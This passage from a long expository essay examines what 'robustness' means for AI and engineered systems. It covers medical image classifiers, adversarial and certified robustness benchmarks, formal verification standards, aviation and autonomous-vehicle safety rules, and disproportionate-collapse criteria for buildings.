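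Without special training, a vision transformer, a newer design that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, scored 0.958 on clean slides and still scored 0.827 under the strong attack. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call such models inherently robust. That claim now looks too strong, since *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes attacks that exploit the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an image. A developer who switches to a transformer therefore has to add those attacks to the test. This is the best argument for keeping the model among the factors that determine what a robustness test must cover.

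The other classifier looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018), in *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen. The perturbation was a change of population, to X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, rather than an attack. According to *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, the classifier's AUROC was 0.85 on its own dataset and 0.70 on the outside images.

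The tuberculosis classifier lost 0.15 and the kidney classifier lost 0.53 under different perturbations, so the losses don't show which classifier is more robust. Tamponi and colleagues list no tolerance for either system, and without one the results can't be used to decide whether either is robust.

The cause of the 0.15 drop for tuberculosis is also hard to determine, because both the population and the meaning of a positive label changed. The Shenzhen images show confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones show features associated with the disease, among other lung abnormalities.

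The comparison shows that a developer can't tell from the word "robust" which test to run, but it doesn't prove that the two uses need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues argue that attacks are a plausible risk in digital pathology, whereas the X-ray model has to expect a change of population. But hospitals also differ in how they prepare slides, and somebody could tamper with an X-ray. The kidney study itself includes a change of source, from the public archive to Aachen, before any attack. Showing that a test is unnecessary for a given use would require evidence about the risks in that use, beyond the fact that two research teams had different interests.

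### A limit on any definition

Even when a developer carefully specifies each part of the definition of robustness, the demands on a system may have no useful solution. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, uses logic to prove this for some sets of reasonable-looking demands, however one defines the terms.

In a simple example, a developer requires that whenever software for reading handwritten digits reads an image as a 7, it also reads every image within some fixed distance of it as a 7. But a clear 7 can be turned into a clear 1 through a series of realistic images, each within that distance of the one before. If the software reads the first image as a 7, it must also read the second as a 7, then the third, and so on up to the clear 1. Only software that reads every image as a 7, or none, can meet the requirement.

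This argument assumes that an unbroken chain of realistic images connects the two digits. If a wide gap separates the classes, a fixed distance smaller than the gap causes no trouble. Hornischer's main theorem does without the chain and relies on four principles:

- If a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a system does not show a trustworthy behaviour on some input, there is at least one input on which it robustly does not show it. A completely black image, for example, should be nowhere near a 7.
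- If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the system into it with a small change.

To see why these principles conflict, suppose an image counts as borderline if the software does not read it as a 7 but does read some similar image as a 7. If reading 7s is trustworthy, then by the last principle it is also trustworthy that images are not borderline. Now suppose some image is borderline. By the third principle, some image must then be robustly borderline, meaning that it and all images similar to it are borderline. The software therefore reads none of them as a 7. But this is a contradiction, because a borderline image must have a similar image that the software does read as a 7. So no image is borderline, and a trustworthy behaviour cannot have a boundary with similar images on both sides of it.

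Hornischer concludes that robustness with one fixed distance for all inputs is too strong for all but the simplest tasks. Letting the distance vary, so that each input has some safe margin, is too weak. Typical neural networks meet that condition however badly they were trained, because the margin may be smaller than a computer can represent. A probabilistic version looks more promising. For example, a language model asked for a fact about Paris would robustly mention the city if the probability that its answer does so is above, say, 70%. One problem is that two properties can each be robust when their combination is not. If they are independent and each has a probability of 80%, they occur together only 64% of the time, which is below the threshold.

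The theorem concerns single behaviours that must not change at all, so it doesn't count against every claim that follows Definition 1. The goal for the COVID-19 model, for example, allows the AUROC to fall by 0.03. A developer who needs a guarantee about individual answers could put a buffer between the classes, in which the software refers the image to a person. A small change could then turn a 7 into a referral, but not into a 1. Which of these weaker goals is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error or a referral, which differ from use to use.

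### Choosing an easy test

If robustness is relative to a goal, a developer can pick a goal that the system already meets. In the kidney study, projected gradient descent succeeded on 50% of the tiles, while an attack called Square succeeded on 24% at the same high strength. A developer who reported only Square would make the system look about half as vulnerable.

Easy tests are common. According to *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning Techniques for Tuberculosis Detection*, about 80% of studies either used the same X-rays for training and testing or did not report whether they had. The review doesn't say how many studies fall into each group. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* attributes a very similar figure to an earlier review, so the two papers may be reporting the same finding. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization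 across two centers* notes that developers of COVID-19 models also often test them on images from the same population sample as the training data. Researchers can do this without meaning to cheat, since images from their own hospital are the easiest to get, and the objection to easy tests is stronger because it doesn't depend on bad faith.

Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of range to the user, which offers little protection against arbitrary choices or superficial compliance. Tamponi and colleagues recognize these dangers and propose narrowing the choice by adding standards for each field under the general ones.

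When robustness is defined relative to a use, the facts of that use determine which conditions the system must handle, and the developer can't choose them. Similarly, the right dose of a drug depends on the patient's weight, but the patient doesn't get to choose it. For a clinic, the conditions depend on which X-ray machines it owns and who its patients are. If a developer leaves the clinic's portable machine out of the stated range, the claim of robustness doesn't apply to that clinic, and anyone who reads the range can find that out.

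The tolerance and the pass mark are harder to defend in this way, because facts about the clinic don't determine how many missed cases are too many. Someone has to decide that, and it need not be the developer. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) used World Health Organization (WHO) targets of 90% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 70% specificity (the share of people without the disease that the system clears). With its cut-off fixed in advance, the system reached 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity on an independent set of X-rays from India.

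The system narrowly missed the WHO's target for sensitivity, though chance might explain the gap. Compared with radiologists in India, who averaged 75% sensitivity and 84% specificity, it found many more cases but raised some extra false alarms. A developer free to choose the pass mark after the test could have chosen the radiologists' averages and announced a success. Because the WHO has published its targets, readers can see both results. No comparable body has published a target for software that ranks employees for promotion, so the objection still largely applies there.

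## The view that robustness is a bound on the worst case

Many engineers call a system robust if no perturbation in a stated set can break it, including those no tester has tried. Under this definition, passing easy tests is not enough. Even a failed attack proves little, because the developer still has to show that every other attack in the set would fail too.

Statisticians who deal with faulty data hold this view, as do many control engineers, security researchers and computer scientists who prove properties of programs. One reason is that attackers look for the weak point. A face recogniser guarding a laboratory door might resist 9,999 out of 10,000 pairs of patterned glasses, an average of 99.99%, but a thief who finds the pair that fools it can wear it every day. The other reason is that an average hides rare disasters. A controller that holds the pressure in a chemical tank on 364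 days of the year has a success rate above 99%, even if it lets the tank burst on the 365th.

The second reason applies even where nobody intends harm. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe adversarial examples as the worst case of ordinary noise and point out that the mathematics doesn't require an attacker. They also say that random noise rarely produces such inputs unless it is large, so the argument for worst-case testing is stronger where there are attackers.

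### Breakdown points and stability margins

The breakdown point of a statistical estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to push the estimate as far off as they liked. Suppose five thermometers in a greenhouse read 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. The mean is 21.4 and the median, the middle value, is 21. If the last thermometer sends 2,300 instead of 23, the mean jumps to 476.8 and the median stays at 21. One bad reading can ruin a mean, so its breakdown point is practically zero in a large dataset. To ruin the median, someone would have to replace three of the five readings, or about half of a large dataset. No sensible estimate of the centre can do much better, because once false readings outnumber genuine ones, they can be mistaken for the real data.

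The median can still move before it breaks down. If the two coldest thermometers both send 2,300, the median rises from 21 to 23, which is still a reading from a working thermometer. When no thermometer is faulty and the readings are normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more data than the mean to be equally precise.

Control engineers use margins for systems with feedback, which measure their own output and correct it. For example, a cruise control might accelerate the car by 1 km/h per second for every km/h it is below the set speed, using a speed reading that is half a second old. If it reacts too strongly or too late, it keeps accelerating when the car is already too fast, then slows it for too long, and the swings in speed grow. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the reaction can increase before the swings start to grow. The phase margin is how much extra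 lag can be added before they do, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full swing.

In this simple loop, the swings die out if the strength of the reaction multiplied by the delay is below π/2, or about 1.57. The product here is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the gain margin, which is the limit divided by the product, is about 3.1. Engineers measure the phase margin at the frequency at which a disturbance comes back round the loop at its original size, here one swing every 6.3 seconds. The phase margin is about 61°, which equals about 1.07 seconds of extra delay at that frequency.

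Each margin covers only one change at a time. The loop stays stable if the reaction becomes twice as strong or if the delay grows to one second, but if both happen, the strength times the delay is 2 and the car's speed swings out of control. An engineer who expects both changes has to include the combination in the perturbation range.

### Distance to the nearest error

For a classifier, the equivalent of a margin is the smallest change to the input that changes the answer. Suppose software inspects machine parts with two sensors. It multiplies the first reading by 3 and the second by 4, adds the results, subtracts a constant, and passes the part if the score is above zero. If a part scores 10, its margin is the smallest change in the two readings that would bring the score down to zero.

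In Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the answer is 2.0. The most efficient change lowers each reading in proportion to its weight, the first by 1.2 and the second by 1.6. The score falls by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and the length of the change is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. In general, the distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, here 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2.

If the tester measures only the largest single change, both readings can move by the full amount, so each unit of change can lower the score by 3 + 4 = 7. The nearest error is then 10/7, or about 1.43, away. If the tester adds up the changes instead, the smallest change that fails the part lowers only the second reading, by 2.5. The software and the part are the same in all three cases, so a radius is meaningful only if the tester states how distance is measured. Measuring the largest single change suits sensors that may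 all drift by up to a known amount. Researchers call this measure ℓ∞ and the Euclidean distance ℓ2.

By the same arithmetic, random noise is much weaker than an attack of the same size. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. Suppose a classifier gives each value a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who moves every value by one unit in the harmful direction changes the score by 3,072. Noise that moves every value by one unit in a random direction mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by about √3,072, or 55, so the attack changes the score about 55 times as much.

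### Robust accuracy

A classifier f is robust at an input x within a radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. As Hornischer's handwritten digits showed, no useful classifier is robust at every input. Testers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the classifier is both right and robust:

Acc(f, ε) = Pr[f(X) = Y and f is robust at X within ε].

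Y is the correct label. With a radius of zero, this is ordinary accuracy.

Even a small radius contains far too many images to test, so testers find an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photos correctly. An attack fools it on 200 of those, which leaves 700. For 500 of the 700, the tester can also prove that no change within the radius would alter the label. The robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 70%. For the remaining 200 of the 700, the tester has neither found a change that alters the label nor proved that none exists. No attack within the radius can succeed on a photo with a proof, so accuracy under attack is never lower than certified accuracy (the share with a proof), as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

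The upper figure can be too high if the attack is weak. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tries to prevent this by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Four published defences in its 2020 ranking labelled 89% to 94% of unaltered photos correctly, but no more than 1.35% under AutoAttack.

Good attacks can still give different scores for the same classifier. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares AutoAttack with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, the attack from the kidney study, on 1,000 photos. For eleven defended classifiers, scores were between 2.3 and 6 points lower under AutoAttack. One classifier scored 48.4% under projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so their ranking reversed. Their gap under AutoAttack is only seven photos,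 which could be chance, but the first classifier's six-point drop is a good reason to distrust a score from a single attack.

### Certified radius

A certificate gives a radius within which the answer cannot change. One way to get this radius is to limit how fast the scores can change. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For the parts inspector, L is 5 in Euclidean distance, so a score of 10 cannot reach zero within a distance of 10/5 = 2. For a network with many classes, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 × L).

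A wide gap guarantees a large radius only if L is small. Brau and colleagues show a photo on which an ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a built-in limit on L had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same photo. Multiplying the constants of an ordinary network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is usually so high that the guaranteed radius is close to zero. Developers therefore hold each layer's constant to 1 during training and reward wide gaps.

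This is difficult with transformers, because their attention mechanism has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Most large language models are transformers, and attackers can also rewrite a whole prompt rather than make small changes to a few numbers.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it works with any classifier. The developer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

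R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability of the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the centre. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula follows from a Lipschitz limit that the noise creates. Moving the input by a distance δ shifts each of the two positions by at most δ/σ, or 2δ in this example. The positions start 2.56 apart and approach each other by at most 4δ, so they can't meet before δ reaches 0.64. Cohen and colleagues showed that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

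In practice the developer has to estimate the probabilities. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the winning label, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least about 0.866, and the radius shrinks to about 0.55. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and every answer takes a thousand runs of the classifier. More noise doesn't always increase the radius. With σ at 1.0, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3 because the copies are harder to recognise, and the radius would drop to 0.52.

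### What a proof covers

Verifiers are tools that search for formal proofs of robustness. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof that the network's answer stays the same within a given radius of an input or a counterexample. But the problem is NP-complete for common networks, and the running time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows. Incomplete verifiers are faster. They calculate a region that is certain to contain every output the network can produce for inputs within the radius. If that region is too wide, they return "unknown" even when the network is robust at that input.

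*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) calls complete verification a growing bottleneck, since better training helps little if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time. One set of test problems in the competition includes networks that their developers had trained specifically to be easier to certify, but a leading verifier had still failed to solve some of those problems.

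ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on formal methods, names four properties that an engineer can try to prove. The examples below use the parts inspector and a car with cruise control.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | The part still passes if each reading shifts by up to 1.4 |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when inputs change | The score moves by at most 3.5 if each reading shifts by up to 0.5 |
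| Relevance | How much each input matters compared with the others | One unit of the second reading moves the score by 4, one unit of the first by 3 |
| Reachability | Whether a system that acts in an environment can get into certain states | A car that starts at 90 to 110 km/h never exceeds 120 km/h |

A stability proof must hold across the whole stated domain, which makes it much stronger than a good score on test examples. It can establish whether the output is stable over a given range, or find the largest range in which it is. ISO/IEC recommends it for any decision by a neural network, but it is only useful where an engineer already knows that the correct answer is the same throughout the range. If a shift of 1.4 in the readings could mean that the part has a crack, the proof in the table would show that the network could miss it.

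The opposite need is sensitivity, which ISO/IEC (2022), in a draft of the standard, described as responding to a change that carries information, such as the crack. A note in the published edition seems to reverse this, with a more sensitive network being less likely to respond to such a change. The draft makes more sense. A proof about sensitivity gives a limit on the variation, which an engineer then has to compare with what the system ought to do.

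A relevance proof covers only the order in which the inputs matter. A reachability proof covers a sequence of actions and their effects, so it also depends on a model of the environment. If an engineer's equations for a car leave out ice, the proof doesn't cover icy roads.

None of these proofs shows that an answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on all nearby inputs. Proofs can also fail because the software that produces them has errors, even when the underlying theorem is sound. Brau and colleagues describe one such program, which certified a network as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share.

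### Where the figures stand

The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and lets an attacker change each brightness value by up to 8 of 255 levels. In RobustBench's 2020 ranking, an ordinary network labelled 94.78% of the unaltered photos correctly but none under attack, while the best of the defended networks reached 65.87% under attack. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 defended models from RobustBench, the best reached 75.28%.

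The certified figures in the table come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled up networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. ImageNet is a much harder dataset, with larger photos in 1,000 classes.

| Photos | Permitted change | Evidence | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | AutoAttack, best model | 93.6% | 75.28% |
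| ImageNet | 4 levels per value | AutoAttack, mean of 30 models | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 | Proof | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 | Proof | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | Proof | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 81.7% is higher than the 75.28% under attack, which would be impossible if the tests were the same. The certificate covers a Euclidean change of 36/255, which moves each of an image's 3,072 values by only about 0.65 of a level when spread evenly, while the attack test allows 8 levels. Comparing certified and attacked models therefore requires checking the distance used in each test first.

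Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 has improved considerably since 2021, when one network reached 61.4%. Hu and colleagues later reached 73.2% without training on artificial photos, which account for part of the overall gain. Networks with a Lipschitz limit lead the certified results for changes of 8 levels per value, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). For Euclidean changes, they share the lead with randomised smoothing, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

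Progress against attacks seems to have slowed. Bunzel's survey could have missed a newer record, because all its CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier, but in October 2026 Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the state of the art. That result took 300 million artificial photos and more than 10²¹ calculations. Its developers estimated that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ calculations, a billion times as many.

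Defended models also make more mistakes on ordinary photos. Bunzel compared each model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of accuracy of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in the 8-level test and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar design, but the loss for exact matches was similar, at 7.9 points.

### Are small changes to pixels the right test?

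Most systems have to handle fog, worn lenses and new scanners, which can change an image by far more than 8 levels. They will never be given a photo in which someone has carefully adjusted thousands of brightness values. Differences in pixel values are also a poor measure of differences in meaning. Moving a photo one pixel to the left can change many values a great deal, yet a person would hardly notice. Protection against attacks also lowers accuracy on ordinary photos, even for a system that no one attacks. At the average loss on CIFAR-10, such a system would make about 76 extra mistakes per 1,000 photos.

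This objection is strong against the usual benchmarks but weaker against the worst-case view, which requires a stated set of perturbations that need not be small changes to pixels. ISO/IEC's requirement for the rotated photo of a car, for example, is a worst-case claim about a change that happens in practice. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count edits instead of measuring distance. Researchers have concentrated on small pixel changes partly because they are easy to define and almost never alter the correct label. RobustBench's maintainers chose them as the most studied case and said they planned to add others. They also listed benefits for security and for handling unfamiliar perturbations, though whether protection against small changes helps with natural ones has to be tested separately.

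The reply works best when an engineer can describe the perturbations mathematically. A single angle describes a rotation, but no formula covers every old scanner or every Austrian accent. For such cases, ISO/IEC proposes verifying "relevant proxy specifications", simpler changes that stand in for the real ones. A hospital could use limits on brightness, contrast and rotation as a proxy for a change of scanner. The proof would cover every combination within those limits, but not a scanner that printed a white border around each image.

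## Transport and infrastructure: holding up within declared conditions

Safety engineers in aviation and road transport usually declare the conditions in which a system will operate, rather than trying to bound the worst case over everything that could happen. They show that the system behaves adequately throughout those conditions, and make it detect when it has left those conditions and respond safely. An automated shuttle, for example, might drive only on six named streets, at up to 30 km/h, in daylight and in no more than moderate rain. If the rain gets heavier, the shuttle pulls over and stops. Its engineers could call it robust even though it can't operate in a storm.

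Transport engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD can include conditions that no formula describes, such as moderate rain, because a sensor can measure how hard it is raining and the developer can test a shuttle in that rain. Formal proofs can cover parts of a system, but most of the evidence of robustness comes from tests and records of earlier journeys. How much evidence engineers need depends on the harm a failure could do, which they estimate in a separate hazard assessment.

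### Aviation's draft rules

In conventional flight software, an engineer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils, but nobody can do this for the numbers inside a trained network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper for the aircraft, railway and car industries, attributes the difference to the fact that data, rather than written instructions, determine what a learned component does. It lists seven challenges for certification, with robustness and resilience as separate items.

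Aviation engineers also distinguish local from global robustness. A camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft is locally robust if a slightly brighter image gives almost the same position. It is globally robust if it still works when the input is abnormal, for example when ice covers half the lens. ISO/IEC's standard on formal methods uses the two terms differently. There, a global property is one that holds for all valid inputs.

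Europe has no final rules for AI in aircraft yet. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists two current texts, a formal proposal and a concept paper that gives guidance. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025. It responds to the AI Act and contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will then apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. The last final issue of the concept paper dates from March 2024, and EASA released a proposed third issue for comment in June 2026.

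EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, and SAE International are jointly writing the industry's own standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved it to the third quarter, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. The slides mention about 1,800 comments from a single ballot, which may explain some of the delay.

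The draft covers only models that developers train in advance on labelled examples and that don't keep learning in service. Aviation engineers rank software by what its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety), and developers may not use the draft for functions that require level A or B, such as landing an airliner without a pilot's help. This restriction is a sensible precaution because it limits the harm from whatever the tests miss.

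For AI that does fall within the rules, EASA expects evidence that it performs safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes requirements, checks that the data are representative, tests in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and monitoring after the system enters service. Engineers draw the process as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, they write the requirements, collect the data, and train and check the model. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and check it again, because a model that works on a developer's machine may behave differently on older hardware with less precise arithmetic.

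Writing an operational design domain (ODD) takes engineering work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a method for writing one and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others for the same use. Two competent teams can therefore declare different conditions for the same function, so a regulator has to examine the declaration as well as the test results.

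### Estimating a helicopter's weight

Helicopters have no weight sensor, so operators add up figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and payload to get a deliberately pessimistic total. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) specifies a neural network that estimates the take-off weight instead. A better estimate would help terrain-warning systems and show when mechanical parts need replacing. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, follows EASA's concept paper and the draft of ED-324, and assumes level C.

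The network receives 14 readings, among them speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart, for a total of 350 numbers covering about 12 seconds of flight. The ODD consists of a lower and an upper limit for each reading. If a reading is outside its limits, the software marks the estimate as invalid.

Valot and colleagues may set these limits more tightly than the sensors' own ranges where they have too little data or the model does badly. A narrow domain has a visible drawback here, because the crew gets no valid estimate outside it and anyone can count how often that happens. This helps answer critics who worry that relative definitions of robustness make the test too easy.

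The study sets separate requirements for performance, stability and robustness. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical helicopter with an empty weight of 2,800 kg and a maximum takeoff weight of 5,000 kg.

| Requirement | Content | Invented helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and estimates that explain over 80% of the variance in weight | Average error below 150 kg |
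| Confidence | A probability of at least 99% that the figure for the whole ODD is within 5% of the test figure | Average error below 157.5 kg |
| Stability | If every scaled input moves by the smallest step the computer can represent, the scaled output moves by less than 0.001 | Less than 2.2 kg |
| Robustness | For any readings within the limits, no intermediate value and no output leaves its specified range | Estimate between 2,800 and 5,000 kg |

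"Robustness" here means only that the arithmetic never overflows, which would give a nonsensical weight. The original design could not guarantee this because one of its functions had no upper limit. Valot and colleagues replaced that function with a clamp, which keeps values between a minimum and a maximum. The estimate is then always a possible weight, but it can still be wrong.

"Stability" has two meanings in the study. Training stability means that if the developers left out a few flights and trained the network again, they would get nearly the same network. Inference stability means that the finished network gives nearly the same weight despite tiny rounding errors. An engineer would test training stability by retraining several times on slightly different data and comparing the estimates. If the estimate for one take-off were 4,100 kg after one training run and 4,500 kg after the next,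 either network might still pass all four requirements in the table, but one network's good test result would be poor evidence about the next version. Valot and colleagues set requirements only for inference stability.

If the errors follow a normal curve, about 1,500 independent take-offs are enough to support a modest claim, an estimate of the average error to within 5% at the required confidence. A manufacturer with data from its worldwide fleet can easily reach that number. But the result doesn't apply to an operator who starts flying from high-altitude airfields that the data hardly cover, even if every reading stays within its limits.

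The performance requirement also limits only averages. If the estimate is off by 100 kg on 95 take-offs and by 1,000 kg on five, the average error is 145 kg, and the invented helicopter passes. It also passes on variance if its take-off weights have a standard deviation of 600 kg. A 1,000 kg error could matter a great deal to a pilot relying on a terrain warning, because a heavier helicopter climbs less well, so a limit on the share of large errors would be useful there. The average is more suitable for scheduling maintenance, because errors partly cancel out over hundreds of flights.

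### What the rules for road vehicles require

ISO 26262, an older safety standard for carmakers, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A driving system can also cause a crash while working as designed, for example when low sun hides a cyclist from its camera. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, and search for unknown ones until they have good reason to think few remain.

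ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds guidance for AI, mainly machine learning, in production vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A draft included a clause on metrics and threshold design.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive without human help, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two legal texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle standards. Regulation No. 185 takes effect only in treaty countries that have not opted out, as the United Nations (2026) explained in a notice to governments.

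According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation, manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor the vehicles after they go on sale. They must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely do all of the driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that manufacturers must describe the ODD and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

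The safety case must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. This standard lets manufacturers choose evidence that suits their vehicle, but "unreasonable" has no numerical definition, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. The UN forum's agenda for November 2026 includes guidance on applying the rules, which is meant to make authorities' decisions more consistent. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

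### Scenarios, kilometres and degraded sensors

Engineers use several kinds of measure in a safety case, and each can mislead on its own. One is scenario coverage, the share of the declared conditions that the tests include. If a manufacturer lists five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, six road layouts and five possible actions by another road user, there are 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 600 combinations. Testing 540 of them would give 90% coverage.

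Real lists are far longer, so testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A common compromise is to test every pair of values at least once, such as fog with a roundabout, or darkness with a pedestrian stepping out. For the list above, 30 well-chosen tests are enough. They would find a fault that appears whenever there is fog at a roundabout, but could easily miss one that also needs darkness and a cyclist. Coverage also doesn't measure success, since a car that crashed in all 540 tests would still have 90% coverage.

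Failure rates per distance do measure success, and anyone can understand them. The difficulty is that serious failures are rare. If they occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−λd).

If a car has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of λ per km, the chance that it drives d km without one is e^(−λd), which falls to 5% when λd is about 3. To be 95% confident that the car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million km, a manufacturer needs about 300 million km without any. A hundred cars that each drive 500 km a day would take over 16 years to cover that distance, and if the software had a major update during that time, the earlier kilometres might no longer count.

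The total also doesn't show which conditions the cars drove in. If 1% of those 300 million km were in fog, the manufacturer has only 3 million km of driving in fog. Even with no crashes, this supports only an upper limit of one fatal crash per million km in fog, which is a hundred times weaker than the overall claim. Distance is a good check on ordinary driving, but it cannot replace tests aimed at rare conditions.

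When a car's sensors are degraded, the most useful measure is often how the whole car behaves, rather than how accurate its camera is. Suppose a car on a motorway has a reaction time of half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 100 km/h it needs about 78 metres to stop. In clear air its camera detects a stationary car 120 metres ahead. Mist halves that range to 60 metres, which looks like a failure if the camera is judged alone. But if the car detects the loss and slows to 86 km/h, it can again stop within the distance it can see.

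A car's robustness to fog depends on how much range the camera loses, how quickly the car detects the loss, and whether it slows down enough. A car with an excellent camera but no visibility check could do worse in fog than one with an ordinary camera and a good check, so a perception score on foggy images is only part of the evidence that a car is robust to fog.

### When parts may fail but damage must not spread

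Engineers who design buildings and power grids often define robustness differently, as keeping the damage in proportion when a part fails. In 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a London tower block, blew out load-bearing walls, and an entire corner of the building collapsed. The explosion was small enough for the tenant in that flat to survive it, but four other people died. British building rules have since required designers to prevent collapse that is disproportionate to its cause.

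A system can be robust in the first sense but not the second. For example, a shuttle with a single camera may drive perfectly in all its declared weather, but keep driving blind after a stone breaks the camera.

Engineers can test a building's design by calculating how much of the structure would fall if each column were removed in turn. Eurocode 1, the European standard for loads on buildings, suggests limiting the collapse to 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. For a floor of 500 square metres, the limit is 75 square metres.

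Baker, Schubert and Faber proposed an index in 2008 that puts probabilities and costs into the same judgement:

Robustness index = direct risk / (direct risk + indirect risk).

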